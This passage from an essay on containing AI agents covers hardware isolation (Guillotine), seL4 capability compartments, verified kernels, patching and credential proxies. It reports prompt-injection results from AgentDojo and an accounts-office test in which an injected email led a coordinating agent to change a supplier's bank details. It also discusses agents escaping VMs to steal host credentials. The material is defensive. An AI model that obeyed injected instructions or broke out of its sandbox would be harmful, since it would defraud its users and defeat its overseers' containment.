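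Some researchers want to start from hardware instead. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes Guillotine, a proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali to run powerful models in a system with no outside network connection, limits built into the hardware, and fail-safes like those of a nuclear plant. One reason is that a rogue AI might study the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it, according to the abstract Schneier quotes in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*. Designers of conventional systems also assume an attacker may do this, but Guillotine is meant for models that could threaten humanity, so even a small chance of failure is too high.

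Alice can't copy Guillotine at home, because her agent's model usually runs on the provider's computers and the harness has to reach it over the internet. She could put the agent on a spare computer, on a network that doesn't reach her other devices. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary that protects the host from the one that protects outsiders and the data inside the sandbox. Separate hardware strengthens only the first, so it protects her laptop but not outsiders, who were harmed in the OpenAI incident.

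### Kernels with proofs

A machine-checked proof can rule out whole classes of kernel flaw. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a system built on the verified microkernel seL4, in which every agent and every tool has its own compartment. An agent has no access by default and can use a tool only if the system's author gave it a capability for that tool before startup. In the paper's example of an accounts office, the agent that reads email has a capability for the inbox but not for the bank, so it cannot make a payment even if an email contains an instruction to do so.

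Alhindi tested the idea on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The test used gpt-4o-mini, an old and weak model by late 2026, and ran 249 attack cases three times each. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could use every function, and 7% of the time when it had capabilities only for the functions its task needed.

A second test replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack required, as an attacker with full control of the agent could. The kernel blocked 73% of these attacks. The other 27% succeeded, compared with 7% in the first test, and the difference gives some idea of how much protection in the first test came from the model's failure to carry out the attack properly. In both tests, the successful attacks used only functions that the task needed. An agent allowed to pay Alice's electricity bill may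 also be able to pay the attacker, because the capability doesn't specify the recipient.

The limits may also have made the agent less useful. When it was not under attack, it completed 58% of its tasks with the limits and 68% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real loss.

Agents can also mislead each other through permitted messages. In 40 runs of the accounts office with a malicious email, the attacker's instruction reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed a supplier's bank details seven times. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice fields. In another 40 runs, the instruction reached no agent. A sandbox mainly controls whether an agent can reach a resource, which CoSAI distinguishes from what the agent may do there.

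These results are better evidence for least privilege than for verified kernels, because neither test included an attack on the kernel. A well-configured Linux system might have blocked the same calls. The proof of the kernel's correctness would matter if the agent attacked the kernel itself.

The seL4 proofs show that the kernel's code matches its specification and that a component can read or change only what its capabilities allow. They apply to particular configurations, assume that the hardware and startup process work correctly, and don't cover leaks through timing. Alhindi's prototype ran on simulated hardware in a configuration that the proofs don't cover. Most existing agent software can't run directly on seL4, although it could run in a Linux VM on top, with weaker guarantees.

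AI is making such proofs much easier to write. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The proof covers a sandbox in which the user can run any program, but the program can't change any files except those that were already open when it started.

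The theorem doesn't rule out data leaking from one process to another, or guarantee that programs will keep making progress. It depends on an accurate hardware model and a correct proof checker.

xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, so the project verified about 65 lines a day. At that rate, even a hundredth of the Linux source, or 400,000 lines, would take about 17 years. This is probably too pessimistic, since the next project could reuse the method and run more agents in parallel. It helps that nobody had designed xv6 for verification. But Linux is more complicated line for line and changes every day. A small verified hypervisor underneath an ordinary desktop system seems a nearer prospect than a verified desktop kernel.

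### Fixing flaws before an agent finds them

Until then, developers can make memory errors rarer with memory-safe languages and harder to exploit with hardware protections such as Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement. Neither would reliably stop a logic flaw like Copy Fail.

Faster updates help against flaws that are already public. Trail of Bits now considers a distribution with rapid updates necessary for running capable agents, because backporting fixes to older versions takes too long. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding an affected machine without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

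This advice conflicts with a lesson from the xz backdoor, which slow updates kept away from most users. Alice could take kernel and hypervisor fixes immediately and wait a few days for new versions of ordinary packages. This can still fail, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without realising that it affects security, and a cautious distribution may then leave the fix out.

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first, and Brockman urges them to do so quickly. Gizmodo called it unsurprising that an OpenAI executive's advice included buying more AI, and warned that agents writing patches without waiting for human review could cause new problems. The advice is self-interested, but the case for it is good. A developer who fixes a flaw protects everyone who installs the update, and an agent in Alice's sandbox has to find a flaw that the developers' models missed. Defenders lose this advantage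 if fixes take too long to write or to reach Alice, and the Linux kernel team is already behind on the flaws that AI finds.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

An agent can't steal a password that isn't in its environment, whatever barrier is used. Anthropic points out that this holds whether the attempt results from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Like some of the designs already described, *Tracekit Box* gives the VM only a placeholder, but its rules are stricter. Its proxy inserts the real credential into only one part of a request, and only when the server name matches exactly. It also removes the credential from replies, in case a server sends it back.

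However, the proxy runs on the host, so an agent that breaks out of the VM and takes over the host can read the real credentials. If an agent might be able to do this, the proxy should run on another machine, and the credentials should expire quickly and cover only the current project. Trail of Bits also recommends monitoring such agents, limiting how long they run and giving them a fresh environment each time. Alice could keep her SSH key on a hardware token that never releases it and requires a touch for each login. The agent could then log in to her servers only when she touched the token, but this would protect her only if she knew which login she was approving.
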